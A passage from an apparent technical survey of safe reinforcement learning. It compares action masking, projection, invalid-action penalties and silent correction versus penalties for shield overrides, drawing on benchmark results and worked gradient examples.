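In the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. With the penalty, the drop in performance was small at a weight of 0.1 but grew quickly as the weight increased, and at a weight of 2 the agent earned −56.1. Its overrides also rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety and to how well A2C already did without a remedy.

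These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the remedies, because each remedy's result comes from the best of four weights, chosen by test return, while the unmodified versions had only one attempt. Many differences are also small compared with the spread. In the navigation task, for example, the standard deviation of TD3's return was about 20 for most settings. The convergence failures and the large gains for A2C on the pendulum are more convincing than the ranking of the remedies.

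Putting the projection in the policy also slowed TD3, which took 3.6 times as long in the navigation task, about 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The reward penalty added no measurable time. Most of the extra time came from differentiating through a general optimisation solver. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) avoids the solver by reducing the safety requirement to one linear constraint, for which a simple formula gives the projection. This makes the projection faster, but it still deletes the perpendicular part of the slope.

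Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the unmodified environment version a strong starting point, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to find. For A2C, differentiating through the projection does not help.

### Masks for continuous actions

A continuous action mask avoids aliasing at the safety boundary by confining the whole policy to the safe set, instead of moving only unsafe proposals. *Excluding the Irrelevant* describes three such masks.

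The ray mask shrinks the action space towards the centre c of the safe set. It draws a ray from c through the proposal u and executes

c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set / distance from c to the edge of the action space) × (u − c)

with both distances measured along the ray. Suppose the full action range is −3 to 3 and the safe range is −3 to 1, so that c = −1. A proposal of 3 then becomes 1, and a proposal of 1.5 becomes 0.25. The two proposals lead to different actions, so the learner can tell them apart. The price is that the mask also moves safe proposals, for instance from 0.5 to −0.25. Because the map is one-to-one and doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, the program can keep using ∇log π of the original proposal. A Gaussian policy can still propose values above 3, though, and clipping those brings some aliasing back at the outer limit.

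The generator mask needs a safe set that is a zonotope, a shape made by adding multiples of fixed vectors, called generators, to a centre point. The agent chooses the multiples, each between −1 and 1, and every choice gives a safe action. If there are more generators than action dimensions, different choices can produce the same action. The agent can still move the executed action in any direction by changing the multiples, so the policy doesn't get stuck as it does with projection.

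The distributional mask sets the policy's density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest, as a discrete mask does. The gradient of its log-density is ∇log π − ∇log Z, where Z is again the valid mass. *Excluding the Irrelevant* treats Z as a constant because the gradient of Z is hard to compute. This is naive masking, and the paper suggests the resulting off-policy bias may explain why the distributional mask converged slightly more slowly.

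Leaving out the Z term can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a Gaussian policy has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the safe set is u ≤ 1, and the agent samples 0.8 with an advantage of 1. The update to the mean is then −2.8, while the correct update is +0.25. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) report that ignoring the truncation severely degrades performance. They estimate Z by approximating the safe set with boxes, which make the calculation easy, and report significant improvements on three benchmarks. Unions of boxes can also represent safe sets that are non-convex or consist of separate pieces.

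*Excluding the Irrelevant* tested its masks with PPO, using ten seeds per setting. On a navigation task, the average return was −71.0 with ordinary PPO, −60.2 when unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones, −20.5 with the ray mask, −13.7 with the distributional mask and 18.6 with the generator mask. On two quadrotor tasks, the masks did about as well as random replacement. The gap was largest on a walking robot whose power limit ruled out more than 92% of the action space. There, the return was 1,942 with the ray mask and 235 with random replacement. None of these experiments included projection, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding aliasing.

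The masks require more knowledge of the safe set than projection. Projection needs only constraints that an optimiser can check, while the masks in *Excluding the Irrelevant* need a convex set whose centre and boundary points the program can compute in every state. The generator mask also needs the same number of generators in every state. Computing such a set can require considerable expertise and solving a separate optimisation problem. On the walking robot, where the set was fixed in advance, the generator mask increased computing time by a factor of 1.6 and the ray mask by 2.7. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than ordinary PPO because it sampled actions with a long random walk. To reduce this time, Stolz and colleagues first draw ordinary proposals until one is safe, and start the random walk only after a fixed number of failures.

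## Why not just penalise invalid actions instead of masking them?

A penalty also gives a correct policy gradient, but the agent has to try invalid actions before it can learn to avoid them. This does little harm if the agent already chooses mostly valid actions. If only a few of many actions are valid, a penalised agent may never learn the task. The agent may also learn to avoid an action before it reaches the states where it needs that action.

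An invalid-action penalty is a negative reward for choosing an invalid action. The designer needs only a signal that the last action was invalid, not a list of valid actions in advance.

### What a penalty adds to the gradient

Suppose the agent makes a single decision and an invalid action costs p. The agent picks an invalid action with probability 1 − Z, so the penalty lowers the expected return by p(1 − Z). It therefore adds this term to the gradient with respect to the logits:

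p∇Z = pZ(π′ − π)

In the four-action toy problem, a penalty of 1 on the third action adds [0.06, 0.06, −0.19, 0.06] to the logit gradient. The factor Z, the total probability of the valid actions, makes this push weak when the policy rarely picks a valid action. For a step of size 1, the same penalty raises the logits of the valid actions by a total of 0.25 at Z = 0.5, but only 0.0035 at Z = 0.0035. When nearly every action the agent tries earns the same penalty, it learns little about which action to choose instead.

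Raising the penalty p discourages invalid actions more strongly. *VAM* (2026), a case study of language-model training in chess, gives the model a fixed penalty and ends the attempt when it picks a move outside a stated list. With a finite penalty, the list is a soft constraint. As the penalty goes to infinity, the best policy never picks a move outside the list, just as with a mask. However, training may not find this policy, and a large penalty can outweigh the reward for the task.

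### The penalty results in microRTS

In the harvesting experiment described earlier, Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask, giving them a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table shows the average return at the end of training.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
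| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

On the smallest map, an agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 matched the masked agent's return, but it needed 14.3% of training to solve the task, compared with 8.7% with masking. With a penalty of 0.1 it needed 51%, and with a penalty of 1 it earned nothing. On the larger maps, no penalty produced a return above 1.

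Part of this gap arises because a random policy is less likely to pick a useful action without the mask. Suppose the worker stands beside one resource. To harvest it, the agent must pick the worker's cell, the harvest command and the right direction. On the largest map, a uniformly random policy does this about once in 13,800 steps. When the mask limits the choice of cell to the worker's and the base's, it does so about once in 48 steps.

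The agents without a mask did find rewards, but they failed mainly because they didn't learn to repeat their first success. On the 10 × 10 map, the first reward came after 1.57% of training with a penalty of 0.01 and after 3.43% with a penalty of 1. (These figures follow the paper's table. Its text gives 3.43% for the smaller penalty.) On the 16 × 16 map, the first reward came after about 0.44% of training, slightly earlier than on the smallest map, yet the return stayed at or below 1.

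Penalised agents did learn to avoid selecting invalid units. Without a penalty, agents on the largest map selected an invalid unit in about 198 of 200 steps. With a penalty, that number fell to nearly zero on every map except the largest, where a penalty of 1 left it at about 50 but other penalties brought it to nearly zero. An agent can avoid the penalty by selecting its worker and ordering it to do nothing, but it then harvests nothing. Huang and Ontañón think the largest penalty discouraged exploration. The scale of the rewards makes this plausible. On the largest map, a random policy selects an invalid unit about 199 times per episode, so a penalty of 1 subtracts 199 from its return, about five times the return a masked agent gets by solving the task.

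Longer training helped somewhat. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents for twice as long, and a penalty of 0.01 then brought the return above 30 on the 4 × 4 and 10 × 10 maps. It beat correct masking on the 4 × 4 map but still did poorly on the two larger maps. Raising the penalty to 0.1 reduced invalid actions but also lowered the return, so a designer who tunes the penalty by counting invalid actions may set it too high.

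### Valid action suppression

Training without a mask can also make the agent avoid valid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression and illustrate it with a corridor that leads to a staircase. "Descend" is valid only on the staircase. While the agent is in the corridor, each update makes "right" more likely and "descend" less likely. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so "descend" also becomes less likely on the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached.

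#### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is a list of features that describe the state, and w_a is a list of weights for the action. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activations of the last hidden layer. With learning rate η, the average policy-gradient step changes the weights by

Δw_a = η E[ π(a|s) A(s, a) φ(s) ]

where A(s, a) is the advantage of a and the average runs over visited states. If a has a negative advantage in all of them, the update subtracts a weighted average of their features from w_a. In an unvisited state s*, the logit changes by φ(s*)·Δw_a. It falls whenever the features of s* overlap with that average.

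Zabounidis and colleagues state two conditions:

- In every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- The features of s* have a positive dot product with the weighted average of the visited features.

Let K be the total fall in the logit of a at s* before the agent first gets there, and let n be the number of actions. If all actions start out equally likely, then

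π(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

With 43 actions, each starts at a probability of 0.023. At K = 5, the bound is 0.00016, so the agent would need more than 6,000 visits to the staircase, on average, to try "descend" once.

#### What the proof assumes

Lowering an action's logit reduces its probability only if the other logits don't fall with it. The proof relies on the changes in all n logits summing to zero under plain gradient steps. The average logit therefore stays constant, which keeps the denominator of the softmax from shrinking below its initial value. If the logit of "descend" falls by 5 and the other 42 rise equally to offset it, the probability of "descend" is 0.00014, close to the bound. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter separately, don't preserve the zero sum.

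The first condition is too weak for the proof, and the lemma that relies on it has an inequality the wrong way round. Being worse than the best valid action doesn't guarantee a negative advantage, because an action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose an invalid action worth 0, a valid one worth 1 and a valid but harmful one worth −4. The average is −1, so the invalid action has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. The theorem needs the invalid action to be worse than average in the visited states.

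Penalising invalid actions can cause suppression that would not otherwise occur, and it speeds up suppression that is already occurring. In the same example, a penalty of 3 lowers the invalid action's advantage from +1 to −1.

The bound is exponential in K, but K need not grow steadily with training. Each step's contribution to K includes the factor π(a|s), so it shrinks as the agent becomes less likely to choose the action. If the advantage stays constant and all states have the same features, the action's probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching K = 5 then takes about 147 times as many steps as halving the probability. An optimiser that enlarges small gradients could make the probability fall faster. In the abstract of the August 2026 conference version, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of gradient steps, which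 would require each step to lower the action's logit by a roughly constant amount.

The proof also treats the features as fixed, whereas a real network changes them as it learns. Training might separate the staircase's features from the corridor's and stop the suppression, or make them more alike. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The overlap condition is easy to meet because many networks use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, so the dot product of two states' features is positive unless the states activate entirely different units.

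The same mechanism affects actions that are valid but usually useless, such as waiting. Masking doesn't prevent this, because the mask still allows these actions in states where they lead to poor results.

#### Does an entropy bonus prevent it?

An entropy bonus guarantees rare actions a minimum probability, but this minimum is so small that it offers almost no protection. The March 2026 version of the paper derives it as exp(−r_max/(β(1−γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. With the settings for the largest network in the paper's experiments, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, the minimum is exp(−500,000) even when r_max is only 1.

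The argument for the floor also relies on the entropy bonus acting at s*, a state the agent has not yet visited and where no direct update takes place. The August abstract corrects this, calling entropy regularisation "reactive rather than preventive".

The bonus can still help indirectly through the visited states. There, the expected push on the logit of a is π(a|s) times

A(s, a) − β(log π(a|s) + H)

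where H is the policy's entropy in that state. For β = 0.01, H = 1 and a probability of 0.0001, the bonus contributes +0.08. It stops the decline if the action is less than 0.08 worse than average. A large penalty would easily outweigh it, and a larger β would make the agent act more randomly everywhere.

#### The evidence from Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested PPO with and without masks in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Only five to eight of these are valid in a typical state. Descending, for example, is valid only when the agent is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. An invalid action does nothing and earns zero reward, with no extra penalty.

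Without a mask, the agent's probability of descending when that was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, that probability was roughly 0.5 to 1, so descending was worthwhile. In a MiniHack task with 11 actions and a default penalty of 0.01 for invalid ones, the agent must open doors to reach a staircase. Its probability of opening a door when possible fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

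The paper also notes that unmasked Craftax agents chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of early steps. This is weaker evidence, since a random policy would choose valid actions 12% to 19% of the time.

The effect on final performance was much smaller. The table gives average returns over four seeds, after a billion training steps.

| Network | Craftax, unmasked | Craftax, masked | Craftax-Classic, unmasked | Craftax-Classic, masked |
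|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

Masking raised the largest network's return in Craftax by only 4%. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 17 actions, the same network did slightly better without a mask. In MiniHack, masked and unmasked agents both finished with returns of 0.9 to 1.0.

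Suppression therefore seems mostly to delay learning in these games. The probability of descending stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, over a tenth of the Craftax training run, then recovered once the agent had reached ladders often enough to learn to use them. Such a delay would matter more in a shorter run, or in a task where the agent almost never reaches the states it needs. The delay in microRTS could have a similar cause, since harvesting is valid only beside a resource, but Huang and Ontañón didn't measure this.

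These experiments compare masked agents with unmasked agents that receive little or no penalty for invalid actions. They support the suppression mechanism, but they don't show how much worse suppression gets with the larger penalties designers sometimes use.

### Algorithms that combine a mask with learning to avoid invalid actions

A designer can sample only valid actions and still train the network to give invalid ones a low probability. In 2023, *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* proposed both mismatched versions of PPO from the third section for this purpose. The off-policy version stores masked probabilities but updates the unmasked policy.

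The paper recommended off-policy masking for most tasks, and using unmasked probabilities throughout for harder ones. Off-policy masking reached the highest return on the two middle maps, but the evidence comes from a single harvesting task, which is weak support for such general advice.

*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (2026) gives further evidence for this, from an agent trained to assign routes and frequencies in optical networks. When its developers replaced off-policy masking with correct masking, training failed to converge on either of two networks, and the agent had to refuse several times as many connection requests as a simple heuristic did. They suggest that the transformer needs the off-policy update to learn useful features. This is plausible, because a transformer trained with correct masking gets no direct signal about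 which actions are invalid. But they had built the rest of the training method around off-policy masking, so the settings may also have favored it.

In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025), a model adds geometric constraints to engineering sketches. Masking the logits of invalid actions made learning worse with every reinforcement-learning algorithm tried. The proposed explanations are that the model lost useful negative feedback and explored too little. The account doesn't include numbers or whether the update used the mask, so naive masking could also be the cause.

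### When a penalty is good enough

*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, 2026) compares two PPO agents with the same network and training settings, one with a mask and the other with a fixed penalty for invalid choices. Each agent assigns computing tasks from vehicles to small roadside servers. A choice is invalid if the server lacks capacity, or if the task has to move and the agent picks the server the task is already on.

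The masked agent's reward levelled off at around 280 after about 500,000 steps. The penalised agent's reward took about 900,000 steps to level off and reached only 240 to 250. The penalised agent's share of invalid actions fell from a peak of nearly 65% to about 3%. With only a handful of servers to choose from, it could find valid actions by chance, unlike the agents on the large microRTS maps. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026) also found that masking helped in a factory-scheduling task, where reward stabilised after 200,000 steps with a mask but stayed lower and unstable without one.

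The penalised agent was more robust to conditions outside its training range. Sayegh and colleagues divided the same total capacity among more servers, so each had less. With up to six servers, the masked agent placed slightly more tasks. With seven or more, its success rate dropped sharply, while the penalised agent's fell gradually. Adding vehicles had a similar effect.

Sayegh and colleagues attribute this to the features each policy had learned to use. In their analysis, features that determine validity, such as free capacity, accounted for 60% of the influence on decisions in the penalised agent and 52% in the masked agent. This explanation is tentative, since the difference is small and the standard deviation for the masked agent was nearly 6 percentage points. Still, a mask only rules out servers that are already full, so it doesn't teach the agent to save scarce capacity for later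 tasks.

Penalties are also common in training language-model agents, which write their actions as text. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) subtracts 0.1 for each invalid action and gives 10 for completing a task. In its household tasks, an agent that took an invalid action at all 50 steps would lose only 5, so the penalties cannot outweigh the reward for success. *BLPO* (2026) uses the same amounts but penalises only output that breaks the required format or that the program cannot parse, and adds no penalty for a well-formed action that the environment doesn't allow.

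*Agentic-TTT* (2026) tested a penalty for invalid actions on an agent limited to six actions per task. A penalty of 0.15 raised the average utility score from 0.467 to 0.510 and cut the share of attempts that used all six actions from 21% to 13%. The agent had learned the action format from examples before reinforcement learning. After training with the penalty, fewer than 2% of its actions were invalid, compared with about 4% when the earlier training put less weight on actions.

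## Should overridden actions be penalised or silently corrected?

If the shield will always be on, silent correction is enough in theory, because a perfect shield doesn't lower the best return the agent can learn to achieve. In practice, a small penalty for each override often raises the return and makes overrides rarer. Too large a penalty can make the agent overly cautious, and the threshold depends on the task.

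### Two update rules

Alshiekh and colleagues always have the agent learn from the executed action and its reward when a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action. They describe two rules for the unsafe proposal. The first gives it a negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid the action without ever carrying it out. The second gives it the same reward as the executed action, which can lead to an optimal policy that relies on the shield. The shield has to stay on under the first rule too, because the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

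Alshiekh and colleagues mostly used Q-learning, which can learn from both the proposed action and the shield's replacement. A policy-gradient program should record only the proposed action, using either the naive tuple for silent correction or the adaption penalty tuple to penalise the override.

In the earlier three-action example, the policy proposes a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Action a earns 1, b earns 2, and c is unsafe. The table shows the average update for two shields, with and without a penalty of 1 for proposing c.

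| Shield replaces c with | Penalty | Return for proposing c | Update to the logits of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 | (−0.06, 0.21, −0.15) |
| a | 1 | 0 | (0.04, 0.36, −0.40) |
| b | None | 2 | (−0.16, 0.06, 0.10) |
| b | 1 | 1 | (−0.06, 0.21, −0.15) |

If the shield replaces c with a, silent correction already makes c less likely because a is a poor action, and the penalty only speeds this up. If the shield replaces c with the better action b, silent correction makes the unsafe proposal c more likely. Proposing b or c then leads to the same executed action, but the logit of c rises faster because the policy proposes c more often. A shield that chooses good substitutes therefore reinforces unsafe proposals more than one that chooses bad substitutes.

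With the shield on, a policy that always proposes c earns 2, the highest possible return. Any penalty above zero breaks the tie between b and c in favour of b. However, the logit of c falls from the first step only if the penalty is above 0.4, because a smaller penalty leaves c better than average until the policy moves away from a.

### The case for silent correction

The main theoretical argument for silent correction is Oh and colleagues' theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. The proof compares a problem in which the agent may choose only safe actions with one in which it may propose any action and the filter corrects unsafe proposals. In both, the optimal value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. A perfect filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals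 unchanged, so the maximum over all proposals is the same as the maximum over safe actions. The optimal values in both problems therefore satisfy the same equation, and because that equation has only one solution, they are equal.

It follows that if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's. The agent doesn't need a penalty or any signal that the filter has intervened.

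The theorem covers only the policy and filter together. In the version of the example where the shield replaces c with b, always proposing c is optimal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the policy to propose b instead. The theorem also requires the filter to be perfect and unchanging.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In one, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions, using five random seeds.

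One experiment with a car compared two filters built around a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate safety. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop safely. The car had no violations with the rollout-based filter and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with unfiltered SAC.

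In the goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered agent often crashes when it drives fast near the wall, so with the filter, more of the training data comes from useful driving.

These results show that silent correction can work well even with filters that only approximate a perfect one. None of the agents received an override penalty, so the results are not evidence that a penalty would have done worse.

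Alshiekh and colleagues did make that comparison, in a small grid world where a robot has to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or another moving agent. In some runs the robot ranked three actions instead of proposing one, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe action. The robot found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty. Otherwise it settled on a worse path. In a second grid world, however, a robot that ranked three actions reached the maximum reward even with the penalty. Both tests used Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action, so they are weak evidence about policy gradients in neural networks.

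### The case for penalties

The theorem establishes where learning can end up, but not how quickly it gets there or whether PPO gets there at all. Krasowski and colleagues addressed this practical question in a benchmark, training agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithm variants: TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They ran each variant with ten random seeds. The penalty was the same for every override.

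On the quadrotor, the penalty tuple gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions of the four tuples, with both action replacement and action projection, but individual results varied a good deal. The table shows test results after training for the four variants that train a policy network. Each cell gives the mean reward (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps in which the shield intervened.

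| Algorithm | Random, silent | Random, penalty | Failsafe, silent | Failsafe, penalty | Projection, silent | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% | −0.27 / 27% | −0.31 / 8% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.33 / 44% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.34 / 41% | −0.19 / 1% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.24 / 2% |
| TD3 | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.26 / 5% | −0.20 / 5% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.22 / 26% |
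| SAC | −0.15 / 5% | −0.15 / 5% | −0.21 / 17% | −0.17 / 4% | −0.20 / 52% | −0.19 / 49% |

The penalty improved the reward in eight of the twelve comparisons and worsened it in three. PPO with discrete actions gained the most. With a failsafe controller, overrides fell from 41% of steps to 1%, and the reward rose from −0.34 to −0.19. For PPO with continuous actions and the same kind of controller, overrides fell from 27% to 8%, but the reward got slightly worse. The standard deviations for PPO were mostly around 0.1, so chance could explain several of the smaller differences.

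On the pendulum, the trained agents hardly needed the shield under either rule, so the penalty had little to improve. The reward was often slightly lower with the penalty. With SAC and projection, for instance, the reward was −0.10 with the penalty and −0.08 without it.

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection puts the executed action on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves only a small set of safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent can have almost no choice. This may explain why a penalty helps on the quadrotor. The penalty discourages the first unsafe proposal immediately, while the reward may not reflect the problem until several steps later.

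Both tasks also suit penalties because the agent has to hold a system steady, usually well inside the safe set, so avoiding overrides requires much the same behavior as doing the task well. In the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, where the shortest safe path runs close to an obstacle, penalties lowered the return of A2C.

#### Tests on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied penalties on a drone that had to fly a figure-eight. Their filter plans a short sequence of future inputs that keeps the drone within its limits, and changes the proposed input as little as possible. In the simulated task, the allowed area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking a limit.

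A policy trained without a safety filter often behaves badly when one is added. The policy keeps steering towards the limit and the filter keeps correcting it, so the inputs oscillate, which control engineers call chattering. To reduce chattering, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept the filter on during PPO training, started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan, and subtracted a penalty from the reward equal to α times the squared size of the correction.

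The table compares agents trained with all three changes to agents trained with none. The filter was on in all these tests. The returns exclude the penalties, and the maximum return was 250 in simulation and 375 on the real drone. Input change measures how abruptly the control inputs varied, so lower values mean smoother flight.

| Training | Return, simulated | Input change, simulated | Return, real | Input change, real |
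|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 199.1 | 3.2 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 305.5 | 154.0 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | – | – |

The return peaked at α = 1, both in simulation and on the real drone. In simulation, the differences between weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 were small compared with the standard deviation of about 14. But every increase in α made the flight smoother, and the agent with α = 10 learned fastest among the filtered agents. A designer who cares about wear on the motors might therefore choose α = 10 despite its slightly lower return.

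For the hardware tests, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. With α = 1, the return was 20% higher than without a filter or penalty during training, but only about 1% higher than with a penalty for violations and no filter. None of the hardware tests used a filter without a correction penalty, so they don't show how much that penalty contributed.

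The simulated experiments separate the three changes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that penalising corrections raised the return and made the flight smoother, though the effect depended on α. This is their most direct evidence that adding a penalty improves on filtering alone, but it comes from one task with five seeds.

### How a penalty can lower the return

In principle, a penalty need not affect the best policy, despite the common objection that it changes the objective and so stops the agent from maximising the return the designer cares about. Suppose the shield never changes and leaves allowed actions alone. The agent can then replace each unsafe proposal with the shield's substitute, earning the same reward without the penalty. The best policy without overrides therefore earns as much as the best policy with them.

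Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue similarly that training with a filter and a penalty should lead to an optimal, safe policy. They add that α affects the result in practice, and that the trained policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

The argument fails if the agent cannot propose the substitute action itself. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a failsafe controller may use continuous actions that a discrete agent does not have on its list of actions. If such an action earned a reward of 3 and the best action on the list earned 2, a silently corrected agent would learn to trigger the override. With a penalty above 1, it would learn to choose the listed action instead.

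A more common problem is exploration noise. Suppose a robot chooses a speed u, the safe limit is 1, and the reward equals the executed speed. The shield lowers any faster proposal to 1. The policy is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, so it can't propose exactly 1 every time. The table shows which mean proposal gives the highest penalised return under four rules.

| Rule | Best mean proposal | Share overridden | Average executed speed |
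|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | As high as possible | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 |
| Constant penalty of 1 | 0.74 | 30% | 0.64 |
| Squared correction, weight 1 | 1.05 | 54% | 0.83 |
| Squared correction, weight 10 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.46 |

Every penalty slows the robot down, because it has to keep a margin for its noise. With a weight of 10, it drives at less than half the safe speed. This slowdown would disappear if the policy's standard deviation fell to zero, since the robot could then propose exactly 1, but losing the noise early would also end exploration early.

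Penalising overrides caused by noise can also change which route an agent takes. Suppose a short route gives a reward of 10 but passes so close to a wall that noise causes three overrides on average, while a longer route gives 8 and causes none. A penalty above 0.67 per override makes the agent take the longer route, even though the shield would keep it safe on the short one.

### When the shield is too cautious

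A cautious shield may override actions that are safe, and a penalty then punishes the agent for good proposals. Suppose action c in the three-action example is safe and would earn 3, but the shield can't verify this and replaces it with a. If the shield never changes, the agent will never execute c, so the penalty doesn't reduce the most it can earn in that state.

The penalty does matter if engineers later improve the shield. After one update of size 1, the probability of proposing c falls from 0.50 to 0.44 with silent correction and to 0.34 with a penalty of 1. After many such updates, the agent may hardly ever try c, even once the shield allows it.

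The effect can also spread to similar states where the shield allows the action, as in the valid action suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe. Silent correction can cause this too, if the substitute performs worse than average, but a penalty strengthens it.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) shows how much an over-cautious shield can limit an agent. The shield is initially given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and it estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the designer allows 20%, a pessimistic shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action.

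Such a shield treats an action the agent has rarely tried like one known to be dangerous. If the agent can never take the action, it collects no new data about it, and the estimate stays poor. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can keep the agent from exploring large parts of an environment, even where the actions are safe.

In one of their environments, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. With their default shield, which is learned and pessimistic, the final policy earned an average reward of 8.27, and 3.9% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86, and 4.5% were unsafe. The agent therefore earned less than half as much with the learned shield and was only slightly safer.

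In 5% of steps, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. This provides the missing data, but the agent sometimes takes unsafe actions during training as a result.

They penalised safety violations but not overrides, so their results don't measure the effect of an override penalty. Such a penalty would probably make the problem worse by discouraging the actions about which the shield needs more data. A designer could limit the damage by penalising only actions whose lowest plausible risk is above the threshold. In the example with a range of 10% to 30%, the shield would still block the action, but without a penalty.

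### Constant or proportional penalties

A constant penalty works for any list of actions because it needs no measure of distance between them. However, it gives an agent far outside the safe set almost no push back towards safety, while a squared penalty pushes harder the further the proposed action is from that set.

Near the boundary, the squared penalty is weaker than the constant one. In the speed example, a proposed speed of 1.1 incurs a penalty of only 0.01, compared with 1 under the constant penalty. The agent therefore learns to avoid large corrections but not small ones, which is why the robot with a squared penalty of weight 1 still triggers the shield in 54% of steps.

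Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried different penalties and found that the squared correction worked best, although they don't give numbers for the alternatives. Their filter makes the smallest change that keeps the drone safe, so the size of the correction is a reasonable measure of how unsafe the proposed action was.

Other shields can change an action by more than its distance to the nearest safe action. If the speed limit is 2 and the shield stops the robot whenever it proposes more, a proposal of 2.1 leads to a correction of 2.1 and a squared penalty of 4.41. With projection, the penalty would be 0.01. With random replacement, the penalty would also vary by chance, which adds noise to the gradient. For these shields, a constant penalty is safer unless the program can calculate the distance to the nearest safe action separately.

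The choice should also depend on how much harm an override does. If every override interrupts a human operator, a constant penalty equal to the harm of one interruption makes the reward more accurate. If large corrections cause jerky motion or wear, a penalty proportional to the size of the correction fits better. If overrides are harmless in themselves, a penalty is only a training aid, and the designer should keep it as small as possible.

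Silent correction is the better starting point when the shield is permanent and accurate, and when the best behavior lies close to the safety limit. It is also better when engineers expect to relax an over-cautious shield later. A penalty is worth trying if the silently corrected agent stops improving while the shield still overrides many of its actions, or if its motion is too jerky. The designer should compare several penalty weights by measuring the return with the shield on and the penalty excluded, because the penalised return favors agents with fewer overrides, even if they do the task worse.

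## Does the learner take overrides into account or ignore them?

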